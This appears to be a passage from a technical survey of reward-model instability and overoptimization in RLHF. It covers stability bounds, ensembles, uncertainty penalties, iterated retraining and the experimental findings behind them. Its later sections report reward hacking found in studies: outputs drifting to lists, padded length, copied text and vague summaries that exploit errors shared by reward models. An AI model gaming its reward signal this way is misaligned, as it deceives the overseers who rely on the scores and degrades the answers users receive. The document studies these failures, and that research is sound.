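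All these results average over the random choices made during training, so they don't limit how much two seeds can differ. Suppose a training procedure ignores its data and picks one of two reward models with opposite preferences, each with equal probability. Its average loss doesn't depend on the dataset, so it has perfect uniform stability. But half the time, two runs with different seeds would disagree about every pair.

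### A stability bound for RLHF

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, apply uniform stability to the language model that RLHF produces. They prove that, on the usual objective of average reward minus a KL penalty, a model trained on n prompts falls short of the best possible one by an amount of order n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many prompts would roughly halve this shortfall if the unknown constants stayed the same.

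The proof assumes that the true reward is a linear function of fixed features. It also assumes feature coverage, which roughly means that the features of any response are a combination of features seen in training, plus a small remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Training can therefore miss some features, as long as they hardly matter for any response. The researchers also use a sharper high-probability bound than Bousquet and Elisseeff's. The sharper bound multiplies ε by log n instead of √n, so it still shrinks when ε is of order n^(−1/2).

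Li and colleagues assume that the true reward of every response is available during training, and they resample a dataset of prompts only. Their analysis includes no annotators, comparisons or labeling errors, so the result doesn't cover a new draw of preference labels.

If a developer used a learned reward model instead, the theorem could at best show that the language model comes close to the one that reward model rates best. Suppose the reward model gives long answers two extra points because of who happened to label the data. More prompts would bring the language model closer to the one this flawed reward favors. In their impact statement, Li and colleagues warn that a stable algorithm will pass on biases in its training data.

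They also find that more training steps improve stability, whereas Hardt and colleagues' bounds for non-convex losses get worse with more steps. The difference arises because, in the linear problem, every point with a zero gradient is equally good on the training prompts. As training approaches such a point, runs on similar datasets also approach similar results. But to reach the n^(−1/2) rate, the bounds for the linear problem require n² steps of ordinary gradient ascent or n⁴ steps of stochastic gradient ascent. With 10,000 prompts, that is 100 million or 10¹⁶ steps. Fewer may be enough in practice, and the paper's simulations, with 24 and 32 features, show the predicted rate.

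### Distance from the truth

Uniform stability compares a reward model with others trained on similar data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, instead measure how far a reward model is from the true reward. They assume that the true reward is linear in d known features and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of ordinary Bradley-Terry training is then at most

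C × √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a constant. The error here is the root-mean-square error in the predicted gaps, averaged over the pairs in the training data. Unlike a stability bound, this result does cover random variation in preference labels. It grows with the number of features and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, like the classical estimate of how much two linear heads would differ if trained on separate datasets.

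However, a small average error doesn't guarantee good choices. Zhu and colleagues prove that in some cases, always choosing the response with the highest learned reward loses at least 0.1 in true reward on average, no matter how many comparisons there are.

Suppose annotators compare responses A and B thousands of times and A wins 70% of the comparisons, but they compare A with response C only once. C is worse than A and has a 20% chance of winning that comparison. If C wins, training without a penalty pushes its score as high as possible, because no other comparison contradicts the result. The reward model therefore ranks C first in 20% of datasets, however many times annotators compare A with B. Choosing C instead of A loses 1.39 in reward each time, or 0.28 on average across all datasets.

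Zhu and colleagues address this with pessimism, judging each response by a cautious estimate of its reward. C's score would have a wide margin of error after only one comparison, so its cautious estimate would be low, while A's would stay close to its learned score. If the data cover good responses well enough, the loss in true reward from choosing this way is also of order √(d/n).

An L2 penalty would help in this example too. With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons between A and B, C's single win would give it a score below 0.01, compared with about 0.41 for A. But the penalty pulls uncertain scores toward zero, which raises negative ones, so it doesn't always favor the better-tested response.

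Zhu and colleagues also considered datasets in which annotators rank several responses to a prompt. The developers of InstructGPT split such rankings into pairs and trained on those. If the dataset is large and people's rankings follow the model that Zhu and colleagues assume, fitting each whole ranking at once gives estimates with lower variance than fitting the pairs, so the same annotations would produce a more stable reward model.

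### Errors the bounds don't cover

The clearest gap in stability guarantees is that they don't rule out errors that persist when annotators and data are resampled. A reward model that scores responses by counting their words has perfect uniform stability, because its scores don't depend on the training data. Its average training loss also equals its expected loss. Zhu and colleagues measure distance from the true reward, but they define the true reward as whatever explains people's choices, so a bias that all annotators share, such as a preference for long answers, counts as part of it.

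The bounds on expected loss also apply only to new examples from the same source as the training data. In the earlier example of relevance and length, where the comparisons determined only the sum of the two weights, a small L2 penalty would make both weights about 1, whichever comparisons the developer draws. If annotators care only about relevance, the reward model would then predict that 88% of people prefer the longer, less relevant answer, when only 12% would. Without the penalty, the developer might have noticed a problem because the reward models disagreed about this answer, but with the penalty they all make the same wrong prediction.

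The limit on changes in log-odds still holds for such unfamiliar responses, although it grows with the length of the feature difference. It therefore guarantees that reward models trained on nearly identical datasets will give similar log-odds for these responses, but not that the log-odds will be accurate.

For deep networks, stability theory mostly does not guarantee even agreement. If a developer freezes the language model and trains only a linear head with an L2 penalty, the theory covers the head. Ordinary reward-model training also changes the features, which makes the loss non-convex. Hardt and colleagues' bound for that case depends on constants that are hard to measure and may be too large for the bound to be useful. Flip rates measured by retraining real reward models are therefore better evidence of their stability.

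## Does an unstable reward model cause overoptimization?

Instability causes some overoptimization. The response with the highest score tends to be one whose score is too high, so choosing it improves true quality by less than the score suggests. But random error of a constant size only makes this improvement smaller. True quality falls only if the reward model makes occasional extreme errors, makes larger errors on bad or unfamiliar responses, or rewards something that harms quality. Retrained models may all reward the same harmful thing, so even a perfectly stable reward model can lead to overoptimization.

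### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose the true quality of responses to a prompt is normally distributed with variance 1, and the reward model adds independent normal error with variance 0.5. The scores then have variance 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.22. The largest of 64 normal draws is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-64 appears to improve quality by 2.34 × 1.22 = 2.9 points.

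The true improvement is smaller. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

true gain = apparent gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

The fraction here is 1/1.5, so the true gain is 1.9 points. The remaining point is error, because the errors average zero over all 64 responses but picking the highest score favors responses with positive errors. Choosing with a perfect reward model would have gained 2.3 points, so the noise lowers the quality users get by 0.4 points and leads the developer to overestimate the improvement by 1.0.

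Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on this overestimate that holds for any distribution of true quality. For normal errors with the same variance for every response, it averages at most

√(2 × Var(error) × log n),

which is 2.0 in the example. The limit grows slowly, by 41% when n goes from 64 to 4,096. But it assumes that the errors don't get larger as the search goes on, and Afrin and Shihab warn that this can fail when training keeps changing the language model.

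### Scoring one model's choices with another

Developers can detect idiosyncratic error by having one reward model choose a response and another score it. In the example, a second model with independent errors would on average score the chosen response only 1.9 points above the mean.

Eisenstein and colleagues ran this test on their T5 reward models. These are the results for summaries of Reddit posts with the largest models, as increases over the score of an average summary:

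| Summaries to choose from | Scored by the model that chose | Scored by models with the same pretraining seed | Scored by models with different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

With 64 summaries, 24% of the apparent gain disappears when differently pretrained models do the scoring, and 11% disappears when the models share a pretraining seed. On the assistant task, with 32 responses, the figures are 19% and 11%.

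The 24% gap hardly changes as the number of summaries rises from 2 to 64. Independent normal errors would produce this pattern, because the second model's gain would always equal the first model's gain multiplied by the correlation between their scores. The implied correlation is 0.76, almost the same as the 0.77 estimated earlier from how often these models disagreed about pairs. For models with a shared pretraining seed, the two estimates are 0.89 and 0.90. The gap therefore seems to be explained by selecting summaries that the first model overrates by chance.

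The test probably misses much of the error. All the reward models learned from the same comparisons, so they would share any error due to the choice of annotators or the sample of comparisons. If half of the error variance in the earlier example were shared, a second reward model would score the chosen response 2.4 points above average. The response's true quality is 1.9 points above average, so the test would reveal only half of the overestimate.

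### When one draw makes the language model worse

A developer usually has only one reward model and could get a bad one by chance. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* illustrates the risk with a language model that can give only three responses. The language model starts by choosing each with equal probability, for an average reward of 1.48. The worst response has by far the noisiest score, so it sometimes scores highest.

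The researchers drew the scores 1,000 times and optimized the language model for each draw. When they used the scores alone, the optimized model was worse than the starting model in 39% of draws. When they also accounted for each score's variance, this fell to 0.15%. That is only one or two draws, so the exact figure is imprecise, but the difference between the two methods is clear.

Whether an unstable reward model causes overoptimization depends on how large its errors are and which responses they affect. In the best-of-64 example, the chosen response would be worse than average less than 1% of the time, because quality varies more than error and the error varies by the same amount for every response.

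Instability alone can even make the language model worse on average if the noise is uneven across responses. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 2.9 and 3, so that choosing at random gives an average of 1.97. If the scores for the two good responses are exact and the score for the bad one has a very large, normally distributed error, the bad response gets the highest score in almost half of all draws. Always choosing the highest-scoring response then gives an average reward of about 1.5. Something similar could happen in practice if the comparisons include few examples of a certain kind of bad response, because the reward model's scores for it would then vary a lot from one dataset to another.

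### Why constant noise does not make quality fall

If quality and error are independent and both normally distributed, the formula from Gao and colleagues makes the true gain a fixed share of the apparent gain. More optimization then always helps, though by less than it seems to. The table compares this with a reward model whose errors are also independent of quality but far from normal. It is exact for 99.9% of responses but gives the rest a random bonus of 50 to 5,000 points:

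| Responses to choose from | True gain, no error | True gain, normal error with variance 0.5 | True gain, rare extreme errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.65 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.14 | 0.00 |

With 10,000 responses, the reward model almost certainly gives at least one an erroneous bonus. The response with the largest bonus wins, though its quality is no better than average. These errors could be specific to each trained model. In that case, retrained models would give bonuses to different responses, and scoring the winner with a second model would reveal the error.

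In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If errors are heavy-tailed, a language model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying as close as we like to the starting model, without improving in true quality. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

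This works because the KL divergence from making a rare response more common is only about

α × log(α/q),

where q is the response's old probability and α its new one. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². Errors above a million then have a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that to one in 100,000 increases the average score by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00016. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the same increase would need a KL divergence of at least 7.6.

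Kwa and colleagues prove that when quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, true quality instead rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

The researchers examined two public reward models, both now old, to find out which case applies. The larger model, Starling 7B, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by Llama 2. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and was extraordinarily unlikely. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.

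This is some evidence against extreme errors, but the test measured scores, whereas the theorem is about errors. The researchers also say that error and quality don't appear to be independent in practice. If errors are larger for worse responses, quality can fall even when the errors are light-tailed.

Noise also does less harm when a reward model adjusts its scores for uncertainty. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyzes a reward model that scores each response by its expected true reward, given the comparisons. The paper shows that any language model's average true reward then equals its average score. In the best-of-64 example, this adjustment would multiply every score's distance from the mean by two-thirds, which corrects the apparent gain from 2.9 to 1.9 without changing which response is chosen. In the example with rewards of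 0, 2.9 and 3, it would pull the noisy score toward a typical value, and the third response would be chosen. The guarantee requires an accurate model of how quality varies and how errors arise, which developers don't have.

### Overoptimization without annotator disagreement

Gao and colleagues measured true quality in a synthetic setup, where a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human annotators. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, with 10% held out for testing. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimized a language model against each one.

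The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

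Because quality fell, independent normal error can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favor length even where it no longer helps. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality fell less.

The labels always favored the response the gold model scored higher, so they contained no disagreement between annotators or inconsistency within one. Overoptimization can therefore occur without unstable judgments. Other kinds of instability may also have contributed, since the smaller reward models could have varied with the seed or the sample of comparisons.

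A KL penalty did not solve the problem either. The penalty only made training level off earlier; the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it. The researchers caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

### Disagreement during reinforcement learning

Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt from the language model and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell, especially with a weak KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

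We would expect this if training moves the language model toward responses on which the reward models are unreliable. But the correlation would also fall if the five summaries became more alike. Suppose each reward model's error variance stays at 0.25. If the variance in true quality drops from 1 to 0.25, the correlation between their scores drops from 0.8 to 0.5. Reporting the spread of scores as well as the correlation would help separate the two explanations.

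True quality also seems to have fallen in some of these runs. The researchers scored the trained language models with a larger reward model. These are its average scores for summaries after training against a single reward model:

| KL penalty (β) | 220 million parameters | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.79 | −0.74 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
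| 0.03 | −0.46 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | 1.43 | 1.73 |

Weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 made the summaries much worse with the smallest reward models, but with the largest, summary quality was still rising at 0.01.

The smallest reward models were the most consistent with one another on the starting model's summaries, the opposite of what we would expect if instability were the main cause of overoptimization. Differently pretrained models agreed on the best of 16 summaries slightly more often at the smallest size than at the largest. Cross-scoring also removed a smaller share of the best-of-64 gain for the smallest models, at 20% compared with 24%. The smallest models may have disagreed more on the summaries that reinforcement learning later produced, but their consistency beforehand did not indicate that quality would fall.

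The damage may also be worse than the table shows, because the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones. When the researchers used a judge that was not trained on those comparisons, a version of Google's PaLM 2, they found more cases in which quality fell as the language model moved further from its starting point. This suggests that reward models trained on the same comparisons share errors that reinforcement learning can exploit.

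Results from best-of-n don't reliably predict what reinforcement learning will do. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared several ways of training a reward model, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model to measure true quality. Three performed similarly under best-of-n, but during reinforcement learning, quality quickly fell with two of the three. Best-of-n can choose only among responses the starting model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can make very unusual responses common.

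### How a perfectly stable reward model can fail

Suppose an answer's true quality is L − L²/8, where L is its length in hundreds of words. Quality rises until the answer reaches 400 words and then falls, so an 800-word answer is no better than an empty one.

If all the comparisons are between answers of up to 200 words, the longer answer is always better. A reward model that scores answers in proportion to their length will then learn to score longer ones higher, whichever annotators, comparisons or seed the developer draws. It will also rank every held-out pair from the same source correctly. But if reinforcement learning pushes answers to 1,000 words, their true quality will be −2.5, while the reward model gives them the highest scores yet. Retrained models would all make the same error, so to find it the developer would have to collect comparisons that include long answers.

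Removing all idiosyncratic error would not fix overoptimization. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as developers average more reward models, the optimized language model approaches the one that is best according to the reward models' average score. If the reward models share a bias, the language model will be optimized for that bias.

### What more comparisons change

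Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, but four times as much data helped substantially, so the improvement came from new comparisons rather than longer training.

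Aouad and colleagues studied the effect of data in more detail, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that each reward model could reach with best-of-n, using up to 8,192 responses. Their theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K),

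where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Past the point where K is about log M, further optimization has little to gain and may do harm.

The results fit this prediction well. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, though log M explained 99.0%. With either formula, returns diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

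The pattern also held, though with a slightly worse fit, when the researchers made the labels random, so that the gold model's less preferred response sometimes won. This changed about a third of the labels, but reward models still improved with more data.

Neither study shows that the benefit of more data comes from greater stability. A larger dataset reduces random variation between reward models, but it can also cover more kinds of response. Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so variety increased along with quantity. Researchers could separate these effects by holding the number of comparisons fixed and varying only the number of prompts.

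### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes. In iterated RLHF, they train a reward model, optimize the language model against it, collect comparisons of the new responses, and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, usually with eight random seeds. The language model had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million, which is tiny by current standards. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and measured true quality.

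In the first round, the gold score collapsed at high KL divergence and became negative when the divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at those divergences, as long as each round restarted from the original language model. The gap between the learned score and the gold score narrowed but did not close, and most methods improved little after the third round.

Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, but by the last round this gave the reward model four times as much data, which would also make it more stable. The version trained on only the latest round's comparisons is a better test of the cause, because its final reward model had no more data than the first one. It also prevented the collapse. The main difference was that its comparisons came from an optimized language model, so they covered the kinds of response that optimization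 produces. This suggests that the collapse in the first round came more from unfamiliar responses than from a small sample. A control that drew new comparisons from the original language model each round would test this directly, because it would change the sample without changing the kind of response.

Retraining the reward model did not always fix a language model that had already learned to exploit an earlier reward model. When each round continued from the previous round's language model, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between the model the previous round started from and the model it produced worked better, but still failed for the worst-affected seeds.

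Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would raise the final gold score by b × d × log k. On this formula, each extra round helps less than the one before, which matches the diminishing returns that Wolf and colleagues found. But the formula also assumes that a and b stay the same and that each round continues from the last, which was the approach that worked worst.

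### Do different draws produce different language models?

The most direct test would be to draw several sets of annotators or comparisons, train a reward model on each, optimize a language model against each reward model, and measure how the results vary. Bai and colleagues came close in 2022, when they optimized language models against reward models trained on one half of the comparisons and scored them with reward models trained on the other half. Several experiments from 2026 change the data and measure the trained models, but each differs from the direct test in an important way.

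The robot experiment in *PrefMoE* changed the size and diversity of the annotator pool, so it doesn't show how much two pools of 50 would differ. Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random, but only once, and they did not train a language model.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deliberately gave a language model wrong answers to math problems as its training signal. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers increased, and even a share of 20% to 30% measurably reduced it. When every answer was wrong, accuracy on a difficult competition benchmark was 11.4% lower than with correct answers. The study shows that errors in a fixed answer key reduce the benefit of training, but it doesn't measure how much the outcome depends on which annotators supplied the labels.

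*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) comes closest to the right design, although it studies AI agents rather than reward models. The researchers collected three separate batches of training data for each of three tasks and trained with eight seeds on each batch. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the agents' results, while the choice of batch accounted for 48% on the hardest task.

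The variation also depended on how the researchers drew the data. On the hardest task, the standard deviation was 0.18 with subsamples of a single batch and 0.36 with separately collected batches. The worst failures, scores below 0.10, occurred in 3 of 10 runs with new batches but in none of 24 with subsamples. If reward models behave similarly, retraining with new seeds on one dataset could miss most of the variation in the resulting language models. But three batches give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to six times it.

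A similar design for RLHF could separate the two kinds of error. Researchers would score each optimized language model using its own reward model, the reward models from the other draws, and people who supplied none of the training data. If all the scores were on the same scale, a gap between the first two would measure idiosyncratic error, and a gap between the other reward models and the people would measure shared error. If true quality started to fall while the reward models from different draws still agreed, instability could not be the cause.

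## Do ensembles and uncertainty penalties solve the problem?

Ensembles reduce overoptimization but do not eliminate it. Combining several reward models cancels part of the error that differs between them but leaves the errors they share, so a penalty for disagreement can't catch a bad response that every model scores highly. In the main test with human comparisons, combining models raised win rates by two to five percentage points. How much the models differ seems to matter more than the rule for combining their scores.

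### Five ways to combine scores

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and then combines the scores. The usual rules are:

- the mean;
- the median;
- the minimum, also known as worst-case optimization;
- the mean minus the standard deviation of the scores;
- the mean minus λ times their variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is also known as uncertainty-weighted optimization.

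Suppose five reward models give response P scores of 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 and −1.0, and all five give response Q a score of 1.2.

| Rule | P | Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.20 | P |
| Median | 2.00 | 1.20 | P |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 1.20 | Q |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.20 | 1.20 | Q |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 1.26 | 1.20 | P |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.68 | 1.20 | Q |

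Choosing Q over P, as the cautious rules do, avoids a bad response if the fifth model's low score for P reflects a real flaw, but it rejects a good one if that score is a fluke.

If we add a bad response that all five models score at 2.5, it wins under every rule, because its mean, median and minimum are all 2.5 and its variance is zero. Adding more models with the same flaw would not help. More models help if their errors average out to zero. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that, in that case, the optimized language model's shortfall in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n reward models, so four times as many models would halve it.

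The cautious rules also depend on the arbitrary constant that each model can add to all its scores for a prompt. Suppose the fifth model's scores for both P and Q rise by 3 points, which changes none of its comparisons. P's scores now run from 1.9 to 2.1, while Q has four scores of 1.2 and one of 4.2. P now ranks above Q on both the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation, where Q ranked higher before. P's mean is still 0.2 higher than Q's.

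A variance penalty also depends on the units of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the means but quadruples the variances, and the rule with λ = 0.1 would then choose Q instead of P. A value of λ that works for one set of reward models may therefore be much too strong or too weak for another.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are limits or approximations of a single formula:

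combined score = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β)).

The combined score is close to the mean when β is very large and close to the minimum when β is near zero. In between, it is roughly the mean minus a penalty equal to the variance divided by 2β. P's combined score is 1.32 when β is 10, 0.43 when β is 1, and −0.84 when β is 0.1. Choosing between the three rules therefore mostly means choosing how cautious to be.

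### A synthetic test in which ensembles worked

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports the most favorable results. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large "gold" reward model, with 7 billion parameters, replaced human annotators and measured true quality. The researchers flipped 25% of its labels at random to imitate annotator disagreement. They trained ensembles of five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the seed, and used them to optimize a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. These models are very small by current standards.

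With reward models of 44 million parameters, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in best-of-n, even with 12,500 responses to choose from. The mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy. All three rules still reached gold scores about 75% higher than the average single model's on noisy labels, and about 30% higher on clean ones. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. On noisy labels, the response each rule chose beat a single model's choice about 58% of the time.

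In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the language model improved much less as a result.

The variance between the five reward models' scores suggests why the cautious rules helped. With noisy labels, this variance grew about 2.5-fold when training maximized the mean score, but by only about 20% when training also penalized variance. Training against the mean had moved the language model toward responses that some of the reward models overrated. Using four reward models worked noticeably better than using three, but adding a fifth helped little.

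Coste and colleagues also optimized against each of the five reward models separately. The models differed only in their seeds, but some led to overoptimization and others did not. Loss on held-out comparisons didn't predict which ones would, and the model with the highest loss was among those that did not. A developer who trains a single reward model therefore can't use its held-out loss to tell whether that seed will lead to overoptimization.

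### Results with human comparisons

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five T5 reward models trained on human comparisons. In a fine-tuning ensemble, the five models shared a pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. In a pretraining ensemble, each started from a different pretrained model. A larger T5 reward model compared the best of 64 summaries with a summary sampled from the starting language model. With one of the largest reward models choosing, the best-of-64 summary won 85.3% of the time. These were the win rates for ensembles of the same size of model:

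| Rule | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Varying the pretraining seed across ensemble members helped more than changing the rule for combining their scores. Taking the mean worked best in these experiments, except with the smallest reward models, where the cautious rules did slightly better.

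The modest gain from a fine-tuning ensemble is what we would expect from the earlier correlations. Scores from two reward models with the same pretraining had a correlation of 0.90, so only about 10% of the variance in a model's scores was specific to that model. Averaging five models removes four-fifths of that, or 8% of the total variance. With different pretraining, the correlation was 0.77, so averaging five models removes about 18%. Any error the models share remains after averaging.

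The differences were larger in reinforcement learning. These are the larger reward model's average scores for summaries with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01), using the mean of each ensemble:

| Trained against | 220 million parameters | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | −1.78 | 1.43 | 1.73 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | −1.31 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| Pretraining ensemble | −0.82 | 2.04 | 2.37 |

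Even the pretraining ensemble did not prevent overoptimization with the smallest reward models. Its score fell from −0.34 to −0.82 when the penalty weakened from 0.03 to 0.01. With the two larger sizes, its score kept rising.

No people judged these outputs, and the win rates may be too high because the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. PaLM 2, which Eisenstein and colleagues used as an outside judge, also preferred the ensembles' choices to a single model's. The pretraining ensemble was clearly better than the fine-tuning ensemble on summaries, but not on the assistant task in best-of-n.

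### Reward hacks that ensembles did not prevent

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which reinforcement learning had changed the outputs, using the 770-million-parameter reward models. They compared language models trained against the mean of a pretraining ensemble with ones trained against its individual members. They found the same kinds of change in both:

- The share of assistant replies containing lists rose to about 50%. It was about 8% in the human comparison data, among preferred and rejected replies alike.
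- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although annotators had preferred only slightly longer ones.
- Those summaries also copied much more from the original. The longest sequence of characters they had in common with the post doubled.
- On a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. A vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

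The paper attributes these changes to errors that every member shared. That explanation is weaker for the lists, because the share of lists reached about 50% for only three of the five members. The mean may have followed that majority, and a minimum might have done better if the other two models really scored lists lower. The researchers didn't report that test. They also didn't ask people whether the new outputs were worse, and some readers may well like lists. But the outputs were so unlike the comparison data that the data provided little evidence for scoring them highly.

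Ensembles are badly suited to detecting this kind of error. Reward models tend to disagree about familiar responses that are similar in quality, but they may all extend a learned pattern, such as scoring longer summaries higher, to unfamiliar responses in the same way.

One alternative is to penalize unfamiliar responses directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from each score in best-of-n, based on an uncertainty estimate meant to identify responses unlike those the language model typically produces. In principle, this could catch a bad response that all the reward models score highly, but it could also reject an unusually good one.

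### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The scores in the two studies are more alike than their conclusions. Coste and colleagues counted overoptimization as prevented if the gold score did not fall. By a similar standard, Eisenstein and colleagues' pretraining ensembles also succeeded with the two larger sizes of reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion largely because they examined the outputs as well as the scores.

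A gold reward model can miss reward hacks if it shares the smaller models' weaknesses. The sample answers that Coste and colleagues published give some reason for concern. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a language model trained against a single reward model wrote a long, repetitive answer. The models trained with the minimum and the variance penalty wrote more sensible answers, which suggests that some of the excess length came from errors specific to one reward model. But these two answers put Seattle–Tacoma airport 43 and 70 miles away, when it is about 14 miles from the city center. The paper describes the answers from these two methods as strong. Two sample prompts can't show how common such errors were, and a language model this small would make many factual mistakes anyway.

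The kind of labeling error also matters, because human mistakes often favor a particular kind of response, while random label flips don't. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes an earlier project that collected 60,000 human comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of articles. That project's researchers blamed annotators who were short of time and used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Every reward model trained on those comparisons would learn to reward copying, so an ensemble of them would too.

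The studies also differ in how far they optimized. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at each penalty strength, roughly until the language model stopped improving on its objective. Coste and colleagues usually stopped at 3,000 steps, though a run of 10,000 also remained stable. The step counts are only roughly comparable because the studies used different language models and reward scales.

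### Does disagreement show where a reward model is wrong?

A variance penalty helps only if reward models' scores differ more on the responses they score inaccurately. Gleave and Irving tested this on summaries and found only a weak relationship. They trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions, and measured how well the variance between members predicted the ensemble's error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so the variance explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

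For many of these ensembles, Gleave and Irving also resampled the comparisons, giving each one an even chance of counting twice or not at all in each member's training data. This improved the correlation slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. They suspected that the members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model, which fits the later results on pretraining ensembles.

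The researchers also used disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label next, a method called active learning. Choosing 4,096 comparisons this way produced reward models no more accurate than choosing them at random. This doesn't contradict the gains that later studies found, because the researchers did not use their ensembles to optimize a language model, and averaging can cancel errors even when disagreement doesn't reliably show where they are.

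Afrin and Shihab compared combination rules on a task with a known right answer. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems in grade-school math, and five automated judges scored them. At least one answer was correct on 44 of the problems. These are the numbers of problems on which each rule chose a correct answer:

| Rule | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
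| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Mean weighted by the judges' error correlations | 13 |
| A perfect judge | 44 |

The differences between the rules could easily be due to chance. Averaged over all five judges, the ensemble beat a single judge by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The ensemble also reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers. Still, every rule missed a correct answer on at least 31 problems that had one. In a separate test, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges.

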